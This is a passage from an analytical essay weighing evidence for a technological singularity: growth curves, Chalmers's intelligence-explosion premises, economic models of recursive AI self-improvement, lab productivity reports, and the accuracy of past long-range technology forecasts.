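A related criticism, made by the historian Michael Bess in *Appendix L*, goes too far. Kurzweil stated that twenty years' worth of progress would take fourteen years, and the next twenty years' worth only seven. Bess argues that continuing this pattern soon leads to absurdity. If each stretch took half as long as the last, the rate of progress would grow hyperbolically and become infinite in 2028. But Kurzweil's rule is that the rate doubles every decade, which is only exponential growth. Under that rule, the third stretch takes about four and a half years instead of three and a half.

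### Curves that level off

Growth in a limited space often follows a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S. The speed of growth is proportional both to the amount already reached and to the amount left below a ceiling. Early on, the ceiling is so far away that it hardly slows growth, and the curve looks exponential.

The table compares a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every period with a logistic curve that starts at the same value but has a ceiling of 1,000. After t periods, the logistic value is 1,000/(1 + 999/2ᵗ).

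| Periods | Doubling | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five periods, the exponential and logistic curves differ by 3%, less than the typical error in von Foerster's population data, so anyone fitting those periods could reasonably choose either. After ten periods the exponential value is twice the logistic one, and after fifteen it is more than thirty times as large. Watching for longer helps only if the ceiling is near. With a ceiling of a million, the logistic value after ten periods would be 1,023, compared with 1,024 for endless doubling.

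Kurzweil accepts that growth levels off, but argues that computing will reach its ultimate limits only after the Singularity, too late to prevent it. He also argues that when one technology reaches its own limit, another takes over, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. In the book that Searle reviewed for The New York Review of Books, Kurzweil promised that some new technology would "pick up where Moore's Law will have left off".

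Modis answers that a series of S-curves can itself form a larger S-curve. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and then there were hardly any left to find. This shows that replacing one technology with another need not continue forever, but it does not show where growth in computing would level off. To estimate that limit, Modis argued that a process still below about a tenth of its final size cannot have much effect on society, so anything already having a serious effect could grow only about seven to fourteen times more. That rule would make a singularity impossible almost by assumption.

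Some of his S-curves did well. He fitted one to American AIDS deaths up to 1988, when others feared for the survival of the species. It levelled off at 2.3% of all deaths, and data for the following years confirmed it. Others failed badly:

- He expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to stop at 33% of the population for a time. By 2024 about two-thirds of all people were online.
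- He expected transistor counts to rise by less than a factor of eight after 2012. The Intel processor that he thought would support his curve had about 3 billion transistors, and Nvidia's Blackwell chip of 2024 has 208 billion. (It is a graphics processor made from two pieces of silicon, so the comparison is not exact, but the gap is far more than eightfold.)
- From the time between releases, he concluded that Windows had peaked with XP and that each version would be replaced sooner. Windows 10 then went longer than XP without a successor.

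Modis's population curves best show how hard it is to predict where growth will level off. The curve he fitted to the twentieth century levels off believably, but the one he fitted to the past two thousand years reaches a ceiling of 1,750 billion people, about two hundred times the present population, around the year 2700. The critics were right that growth saturates, and Kurzweil has so far been right that the ceiling on computing was further off than Modis thought, but neither could tell from the early part of the curve where the ceiling was.

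### Faster machines and the missing software

Even a perfect forecast of computing power would not show when machines will think. Lanier objected in 2000 that somebody would have to write the software that starts the process, and that humans had given "absolutely no evidence of being able to write such software". He thought enthusiasts avoided this problem by supposing that computers would become clever on their own through Darwinian evolution. He added that real computers break for reasons people cannot always analyse, and that old design decisions make them hard to improve.

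Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves developed the objection in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011. They argued that software as capable as a human mind would require a scientific understanding of the mind, and that this understanding does not grow exponentially. They described a "complexity brake": the more researchers learn about a natural system like the brain, the more specialised knowledge and the more complicated theories they need to go further. Breakthroughs come irregularly, and nobody can plot them in advance the way they might plot chip prices.

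Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient", as AI Impacts quotes him, and argued that the software would come from copying the brain. He said that the resolution of brain scanners and the databases of brain-scanning information were doubling every year, and he expected working models to follow closely. In the same magazine he answered Allen and Greaves with his argument from the small size of the genome. AI Impacts points out that he never measured progress in copying the brain in years or compared it with the progress of hardware, so his argument gives no reason to expect the software and hardware to arrive together.

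Kurzweil's broader reply is that specialists suffer from "scientist's pessimism" because the difficulty of their daily work hides the long-term trend. He cites biochemists who doubted in 1990 that anyone could read the human genome in fifteen years, after a year's work had covered a ten-thousandth of it. If the amount covered doubles each year, a gap of that size closes in about fourteen years. The example is a good argument against careless pessimism, but it relies on a target whose size was roughly known, and nobody can say what fraction of a mind's software exists.

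AI has since advanced by a route that neither side stressed. Engineers wrote comparatively short learning programs and ran them on huge amounts of data, rather than copying the brain from scans or writing the abilities of systems such as GPT-4 line by line. More computing power generally produced more capable systems, so better hardware replaced much of the software that people would otherwise have had to write. Lanier had mocked the hope that computers would "somehow" become smart, and training is now a fairly exact account of how they do. Hofstadter, who shared the doubt about software, changed his mind partly because of such systems.

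This seriously weakens the strong form of the objection, that faster machines cannot help until somebody understands intelligence, but it gives less support for a specific date. Learning programs still depend on good data and on human ideas about how to train them, and most respondents to the AAAI's 2025 survey doubted that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. Nobody has a chart that converts computing power into the year when a machine will be able to do a given job.

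The scaling that improved AI also differs from the kind Kurzweil plotted. By most estimates, the computing power used to train the largest AI models grew about four- or fivefold a year from 2010 to the mid-2020s, though estimates for the newest models are uncertain because leading companies rarely publish the figures. Price-performance that doubles every sixteen months accounts for a factor of only about 1.7 a year. The remaining factor of two to three came from companies buying more chips and running them for longer. Five more years of that growth in spending would multiply the cost of a training run by roughly a hundred, so either budgets will soon stop growing so fast or AI will have to earn much more money. AI systems that take over research could change this calculation, but that argument doesn't rest on extending a price curve.

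The historical curves do not give a date for the singularity, but that is not evidence that it is far off. In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson guessed that human-level AI was many centuries or even millennia away. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Moore's law was useless for timing AI, but that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build it for knowledge that it was distant. He wrote that atomic energy had looked fifty years off or impossible when it was a century away, and still looked that way when it was five years away.

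## Would machines that improve machines bring about a singularity?

Good based his forecast on a mechanism rather than a historical curve. He thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Chalmers divided the argument into three premises.

Chalmers's *equivalence* premise is that AI at least as intelligent as an average human will exist within centuries. The *extension* premise is that AI more intelligent than any human will follow within decades. The *amplification* premise is that this AI will lead, within further decades, to AI far more intelligent than any human. All three hold only "absent defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build others. A nuclear war, a legal ban or a lack of interest would each be a defeater. He thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, because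 people or the machines themselves might choose not to continue.

### Which premise do the critics deny?

Most early critics attacked the equivalence premise. Chalmers defends it mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine, and that people will eventually be able to simulate its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Lucas, Dreyfus and Penrose denied that a computer could do this. Chalmers answers that AI need not be an ordinary computer. If the brain uses some exotic quantum process, as Penrose believes, engineers could build a machine that uses it too. Searle's objection does not affect the premise, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone.

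In his 2012 reply to the 26 commentaries, Chalmers counted about seven wholehearted sceptics and found that only three of them had engaged with the argument in detail. One was Arkady Plotnitsky, from cultural studies, who thought the brain might be too complex to emulate. Chalmers allowed a century for simulating cells and their connections, another for any remaining structure, and a third for the body and its surroundings, though he admitted these were rough guesses. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that ordinary computers can never create machines of a more powerful mathematical class, so no chain of them could reach superintelligence. Chalmers replied that a mouse and Einstein may belong to the same class, so machines could improve a great deal within it.

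Fewer people dispute extension. It holds if people build AI by a method they can keep improving, and not every method qualifies. Chalmers notes that sexual reproduction, the usual way of making human-level intelligence, would not necessarily produce geniuses if people got better at it. Similarly, emulating a brain more accurately only produces a more accurate copy. But engineers can usually improve a learning program or train it for longer. To deny extension, a critic would have to believe that human intelligence is at or near a limit, or that people happen to be unable to build anything cleverer than themselves.

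Amplification depends on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He knew this was the weak point of his argument. A 10% gain in one generation might lead to only 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and if the gains kept halving forever, they would total only about 21%. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected in 2012 that a series of shrinking improvements reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions ruled out steps below a minimum size. They do, but that leaves open whether every generation can manage a full step. He admitted that he had no conclusive argument for the thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

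A teacher in a Berkeley audience offered a parody that shows the difficulty with Good's argument. Training teachers is part of teaching, so a "superteacher" who surpassed every existing teacher would train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen. Chalmers suggested that the brain's fixed capacity might bring diminishing returns, and that a defender of Good could say AI design is different. That may be true, but the form of Good's argument can't show it, because the parody has the same form.

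Chalmers's own evidence was brief. He pointed out that a relatively small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed: a computer in Turing's case, and nothing important in the other. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, objected in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that this example comes from a single moment very early in the history of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He also doubted that the example concerns intelligence, because many of Turing's contemporaries may have been cleverer than Turing but unable to design a computer.

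### How strong does the feedback have to be?

Economists have a way of stating the dispute that doesn't depend on Turing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Progress in the model depends on how much research people do and on how hard the next improvement has become. If AI does all the research, and the amount of research rises in step with AI's own capability, the model reduces to

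growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

where A is AI capability and c is a constant. λ is the return to research effort. When λ is 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress, and λ is lower when researchers duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another's results. β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. When β is 1, each doubling of capability makes a further 1% improvement twice as hard.

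Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. The table assumes that β is 1 and that the first doubling takes one year.

| Doublings | Capability reached | Total time if λ = 1.2 | Total time if λ = 1 | Total time if λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2 | 4 times | 1.9 years | 2 years | 2.1 years |
| 5 | 32 times | 3.9 years | 5 years | 6.7 years |
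| 10 | 1,024 times | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 7.2 years | 20 years | 101 years |

With λ at 1.2, the tenth doubling takes about 15 weeks, and the total time never exceeds about 7.7 years however many doublings follow, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. With λ at 0.8, the tenth doubling takes three and a half years, and each later one takes longer. But after two doublings, when capability has quadrupled, the elapsed time in the two cases differs by only about three months, so an observer inside an AI company might not be able to tell which case they were in.

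Good was therefore wrong to say "unquestionably", because progress could slow down even if machines took over all AI research. The model is also too simple, because λ and β may change. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will help more with some parts of the work than with others, which would produce growth spurts that later fade.

### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that growth would stay fast for long enough, and one of them is about β. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the fish near the surface bite first and those that remain are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. His most relevant example is a finding by the economist Nicholas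 Bloom and colleagues that the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued only because companies kept adding researchers and money.

The eighteen-fold fall is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion when set against what the researchers achieved. Transistor counts doubled every two years, or about 21 times in that period, so the industry needed roughly 15% more research effort per doubling to keep up the same pace. In the growth model, with λ at 1, that makes β about 0.2. If the number of researchers had doubled every time the transistor count did, chip progress would have accelerated enormously. Bloom's figures show that ideas get harder to find, but not that this happens faster than a self-improving system could add research effort.

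Thorstad anticipates part of this reply. He says that the easy discoveries run out because of the problem, not because of who is working on it, so using machines would not help. He is right that machines would face the same shortage of easy discoveries, but they could still do much more research. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the general point that progress can accelerate in calendar time even as improvements require more and more work, provided that the amount of work done grows faster.

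The same figures do weaken a stronger claim. Bostrom modelled an explosion in which intelligence goes to infinity in 18 months. He assumed that each gain in intelligence makes the next one easier, and he cited Moore's law as an example of steady improvement from roughly constant effort. Thorstad points out that the effort was nowhere near constant. Bostrom's model needs ideas to get easier to find, and the history of chips is evidence against that.

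Past attempts to build tools that improve tools offer another test. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) includes a 2008 exchange in which Hanson discussed Douglas Engelbart's attempt. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create tools that would help his team make better tools. He understood in detail what those tools would look like, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. His team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users. He thought bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth of the world economy.

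Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's project was not recursive enough. In his view, what matters is how quickly the output of a process becomes an input to it. Engelbart's software helped his engineers work but didn't change their brains. An AI system that improved its own learning algorithm would improve the part that does the thinking. This difference is real, but it doesn't fully answer Hanson. A company running millions of AI researchers might have its own large community of makers, but it would still need users to find out which improvements are any good. Hanson said that he didn't see why AI systems would build on earlier successes better than human teams with tools do.

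Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, later suggested that each side stop trading analogies and write down the curve of returns it expects from reinvesting intelligence in more intelligence. Each side should also say which versions of its opponents' curves history has already refuted. Economists have since done something close to this.

### Bottlenecks, physical limits and the measure of intelligence

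Even if λ exceeds β, a single slow step can limit the speed of the whole process. Thorstad gives the example of an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the work can go faster and the rest can't, so it can never run more than ten times as fast. This would not have troubled Chalmers much. In 2012 he argued that speed and numbers alone could bring about something close to a singularity, and asked readers to imagine a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. But much of the Manhattan Project consisted of building enormous plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and faster thinking could not have built them in a second. Still, a tenfold acceleration would fit a decade of progress into a year, so a bottleneck of the size in Thorstad's example would prevent a mathematical singularity but not an upheaval.

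Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways in which such a spurt could end. AI might speed up one algorithm but not another that is equally necessary, and the unimproved one would then take up most of the computing time. An algorithm can also be close to its maximum efficiency. If a program already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, improving the program can at most double its speed.

Thorstad's argument from physical limits is weaker. He notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Both facts matter for chips, but companies keep buying more chips, so the world's stock of AI computing power has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Physical limits guarantee that growth stops somewhere, but they would refute the amplification premise only if they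 stopped it near the human level.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. Computing power grew exponentially in all of them, while performance rose roughly in a straight line. Transistor counts rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, and Thorstad doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

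Whether AI progress looks linear or exponential depends heavily on the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings are built so that a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one, whatever the level of the players. If a player's rating rises in a straight line, the odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore rise exponentially. Chalmers warned that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument works, there is probably another, such as a logarithmic one, on which it fails. Neither side can therefore settle the dispute by choosing a scale. An intelligence explosion requires better AI to speed up AI research by enough, and researchers can measure that effect without deciding how much more intelligent anything has become.

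Thorstad also argues that a claim this extraordinary needs extraordinary evidence. How extraordinary it is depends on the version. Bostrom's claim of infinity in 18 months is far bolder than Chalmers's, which allows decades for each step and requires the proportionality thesis to hold only until machines reach superintelligence. But even Chalmers's version is a strong claim, and Thorstad is right that its defenders have to support it with more than a mechanism that might work.

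### Attempts to measure the loop

In 2025 two pairs of researchers tried to estimate parts of the loop. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, concluded from past returns to software research that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI did the research, though the data did not rule out the opposite. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu asked whether a company short of computing power could make up for it with more researchers. AI researchers learn a great deal by running experiments, and OpenAI is estimated to have used only about 10% of its 2024 research computing for final training runs. If every new idea needs an expensive test, a million automated researchers would mostly be waiting for computing power. Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers depending on whether they accounted for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier. In the 2026 paper, they and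 their co-authors call these findings inconclusive.

Cunningham and colleagues set out to estimate the whole loop. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. Their condition for *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that progress would go on speeding up without any more people or computing power, is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

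- The return to research compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. Both roughly tripled each year, so the authors put it at 1.
- The response of capability to better algorithms is about 6.5. This means that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the index.
- The response of research to capability is how much more research gets done for each extra point. Almost no direct evidence exists for it.

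The product exceeds 1 if each extra point raises research productivity by more than about 15% (1 divided by 6.5). Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by more than that.

The authors compared this with a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when the benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of 9% per point. The authors conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, but are getting stronger. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain per point would be further below the threshold.

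The conclusion is more fragile than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The 9% is an average, and if the whole gain came in the second half of those 16 points, the figure for that half would be about 17%, which is above the threshold. The threshold also depends on how fast algorithms improve. The paper assumes that they become three times as efficient each year, but it also cites an estimate of ten times, which would lower the threshold to about 7% if nothing else changed. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than the paper assumes, which would lower the return to research and raise the threshold.

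Better algorithms may also need more computing power before they help. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that past algorithmic improvements worked much better in large models than in small ones. If this pattern were extreme, better algorithms would soon stop helping unless companies also trained bigger models. Phil Trammell, another of the 2026 authors, has argued that limits on how far researchers can work in parallel, which correspond to a low λ, could delay a singularity even after machines do all the research.

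In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the researchers behind the estimate call its calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They find none of the proposed bottlenecks overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their reading seems fair. The estimate is useful mainly because it identifies the number that needs to be measured, which the companies could do if they wanted to.

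### What the laboratories report

For now, most of the evidence comes from the companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a progression from early chatbots that wrote short snippets for people to copy to agents that write and edit entire files. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding agent, and that code output per person has risen eightfold. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August.

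None of these figures measures progress in AI. Spending is an input, and a person with a coding agent may write eight times as much code because code now takes less effort to write. People also judge their own productivity badly. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown is out of date, but the warning about self-reports still applies. In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers put their own gain at between 1.4 and 2 times, well short of the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

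A better test is whether AI systems make discoveries that move the work forward. METR tested this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, 82 successive improvements had made the training 33 times as fast. Each further 1% speedup took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at an assumed wage, and they spent most of that time on ideas that failed. METR then let six AI models start from a highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 each to spend, but they made only small contributions.

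That was a demanding test, since the contestants had already gone over the program 78 times. But an intelligence explosion would consist largely of such work. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps with the harvest. If the robot reaches only the lower branches, it will clear them quickly and leave the rest to people. The harvest speeds up at first, so someone who measured it in the first week would badly overestimate the robot. The prediction for AI depends on whether each new model can make improvements that the last one could not, and so far each one has.

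Research decisions are harder to automate than code, but there is some sign of progress. Anthropic compared its researchers' choices during their work with those Claude would have made. Models from 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. However, the company was judging its own product, and choosing between options is easier than thinking of them.

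The pace of AI progress itself is evidence against all this. By Anthropic's own count, AI now leads about a quarter of its research, but the company has not found a sustained doubling in the speed at which its models improve. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, made a similar case that September in the essay *Where's the "Intelligence Explosion"?*, arguing that results on OpenAI's tests of real research tasks had stayed flat. The two kinds of evidence can both be right. If coding takes up a third of a project and becomes instantaneous, the project still takes two-thirds of the time, a speed-up of only 1.5 times. For the same reason, a lack of acceleration now is weak evidence about what would happen if AI took over the remaining two-thirds.

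Some of the disagreement is also about what "recursive self-improvement" means. In its note, METR points out that some people use the term whenever AI helps to improve AI at all, while others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential or for machines that work without people. Recursive self-improvement began years ago by the loosest definition, but nobody has shown that it has begun by the strictest.

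### Would the rest of the economy notice?

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in economic data. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he reasoned that if computers can easily replace labour and other inputs, then as computing gets cheaper, productivity growth should speed up and owners of capital should receive a growing share of income. He checked several such predictions, mostly against American data, and most failed. Productivity growth had slowed, and capital's share of income had risen so gradually that the trend would need many decades to matter. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near.

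His data came from before the present generation of AI, and his tests could detect a singularity only once it had spread through the economy. They provide little evidence about an acceleration that begins inside a few companies. More recent figures are consistent with his, however. In a survey of over 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

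The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such delays are normal. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products and getting them adopted, and argue that adoption is limited by how fast people and organisations can change. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. Hospitals and courts have good reasons to be slower still. On this view, even very rapid progress in the laboratory would spread gradually, giving people time to adjust.

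One reply is that the feedback loop does not need the rest of the world, because AI companies are the first users of their own systems and can adopt a new model on the day they finish training it. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones enter their condition for acceleration. Chalmers allowed for the same possibility in 2010, noting that an ability such as programming could amplify itself, and that other abilities would follow only to the extent that they were connected with it.

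Narayanan and Kapoor therefore give more reason to expect limited consequences from an intelligence explosion than to doubt that one could happen. But slow adoption could also weaken the loop by reducing investment. Companies pay for chips and experiments partly from revenue, but mostly with money raised on investors' expectations of future revenue. If customers take twenty years to find uses for the technology, investors are unlikely to wait. Local opposition is another obstacle, and led American developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. An acceleration driven purely by software might avoid these obstacles, provided that better algorithms don't need bigger machines. If they do, opposition from a few hundred residents at a planning meeting could slow it down.

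## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

A dated singularity forecast still rests largely on its author's judgement, because neither the historical curves nor the feedback loop gives a reliable date. A few researchers have tested this kind of judgement by scoring old technology forecasts. Their overall figures range from 14% to 76% correct, and much of the difference comes from how they scored the forecasts.

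### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they considered "very likely" before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to grade each item from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). An item passed if its average grade was 2 or lower, and about 45% passed. The standard was strict, since an item failed if seven judges gave it a 2 (a good prediction that had come true) and the eighth gave it a 3 ("not yet").

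The highest-rated forecasts were for cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to the home and lasers. The lowest-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Forecasts about computers and communication were about 80% correct, while those in every other field were less than about 50% correct. Albright suggested that forecasters did better on computing because it had already been getting steadily cheaper and more capable by 1967, which gave them a trend to follow.

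Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the list. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, considered whether they meant only that each item had a good chance. He rejected that reading because they had added a second list of 25 "less likely" items, on which they would accept even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Those odds allow probabilities of up to 83%, so Kahn and Wiener must have thought the first hundred items were even more likely. If they gave each of the hundred a 90% chance and 45 came true, their average Brier score was 0.45. Answering 50% every time would have given them a better score of 0.25.

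### From 14% to 76%

The lowest figure comes from Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. One of them, Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, had earlier prepared a retrospective of published forecasts for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). The team tested nine features of a forecast and found that only two, method and time horizon, significantly affected accuracy. Quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, compared with 14% of those for eleven years or more.

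The highest figure comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). Kott and Perconti, who both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, took 81 statements about the year 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. They asked ten senior Army scientists to score the statements for accuracy, and the average score was 0.76 out of 1. Forecasts about information technologies again scored higher than those about physical ones, at 0.87 compared with 0.65.

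These two teams judged success differently. Fye and colleagues checked the predicted year, allowing an error in either direction of 30% of the time between the forecast and that year. Kott and Perconti checked only whether the technology existed in any developed country by 2020, and a tested prototype was enough. Suppose somebody predicted in 2000 that a device would appear in 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success, but Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because the device appeared before their window opened in 2014.

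Kott and Perconti were lenient in other ways. They left out statements too vague to assess and turned "it is possible that X" into "X will happen", so a forecaster could get full credit for mentioning a possibility. Their list also includes opposing predictions, which makes it likely that some will be correct. One prediction was that an aerial gunship would carry an electromagnetic gun, and another was that no ground or air platform would have one. They did not count the important technologies that all five sources had missed, which they call perhaps the most profound limitation of their study.

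Kott and Perconti report that Fye and colleagues removed forecasts looking more than twenty years ahead as outliers, so the most pessimistic figure, 14%, does not cover the range that matters most for singularity forecasts.

Two other studies do cover long ranges. In 1981 forecasters predicted that nine of 18 possible developments in mental health care would happen over the next thirty years and that the other nine would not. They were right about 13, or 72%, though someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared half a century of American predictions with what followed. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject made no difference. People were also significantly worse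 at predicting a technology's effects than at predicting the technology itself, which matters here because a singularity forecast is mostly about effects.

### What a hit rate leaves out

Muehlhauser looked for better evidence and commissioned the team behind the 14% figure to do a follow-up that concentrated on long-range forecasts. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from any of this evidence.

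Some forecasts were hard to judge partly because they were vague. One forecast from 1964 was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The early internet fulfilled it on time if thousands of users count as wide access, but the forecast was more than a decade too early if it takes a billion. Another forecast from that year was that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, and a judge would have to decide whether that is enough to fulfil the forecast.

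The forecasters also seldom gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Few studies recorded how hard the forecasts were. A forecaster could score 100% by making only easy forecasts, such as Muehlhauser's example that the world's population will still exceed five billion in ten years. To measure skill, we would need to know how a simple rule, or a poll of educated people at the time, would have done on the same questions. Fye and colleagues did compare their forecasts with random guesses, but Muehlhauser found the comparison unconvincing.

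He was almost as critical of the popular claim that experts cannot forecast more than five years ahead. The claim comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political and economic forecasts, which he collected from experts over many years. Their accuracy did decline towards chance at about five years, but less steeply than Muehlhauser had assumed. When Tetlock published in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due and none of the 25-year ones had. His questions were also about subjects such as elections and defence budgets. One scandal can decide whether a party wins a majority, whereas the price of computing fell for decades under governments of every kind.

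### Three novelists and two graders

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, tried a simpler approach. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and sceptics often replied that nobody can predict so far ahead. He wanted forecasters who had thought about technology but were not famous for being right, so he chose the "Big Three" science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century: Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The consultancy Arb Research searched about a third of their non-fiction and scored the predictions it found. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports the results for predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead.

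| Writer | Correct, leaving out ambiguous cases and near misses | Correct, counting those as wrong | Correct among difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 35% | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 40% | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 28% | 1 of 17 (6%) |

Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and read books, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky judged Asimov's forecasts impressive, Heinlein's bad and Clarke's somewhere in between. Karnofsky argued that forecasts about AI would be worth taking seriously even if they were only as good as Asimov's.

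Dan Luu, a software engineer, disagreed in a post that September. He took his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions exactly as written. None of the forecasters he could score got more than 10% right, and the physicist Michio Kaku got 3%.

Luu thought Karnofsky and Arb had graded too kindly. He argued that near misses should count as misses and that some of the supposed hits were not predictions at all. Arb had marked as "unambiguously right" a passage that asks whether computers might make professional sport too predictable to enjoy. The passage consists of questions, so nothing could have proved it wrong. Luu's complaint is fair, but even if every ambiguous case and near miss counts as an error, which is harsher than Luu's own rule, Asimov's score falls only from 44% to 35%, still well above that of any futurist Luu graded. Someone would have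 to regrade the hits to find out how much further his score should fall.

A small test by the forecasting group Sage shows that a forecast's score can depend on who grades it. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had language models find and score the predictions in one Asimov article. The models gave the same score as Arb's graders on 7 of the 10 predictions that both had found, and generally scored the other three more harshly. Spicer had adjusted his instructions to bring the models' scores closer to Arb's, so graders working independently might agree less often.

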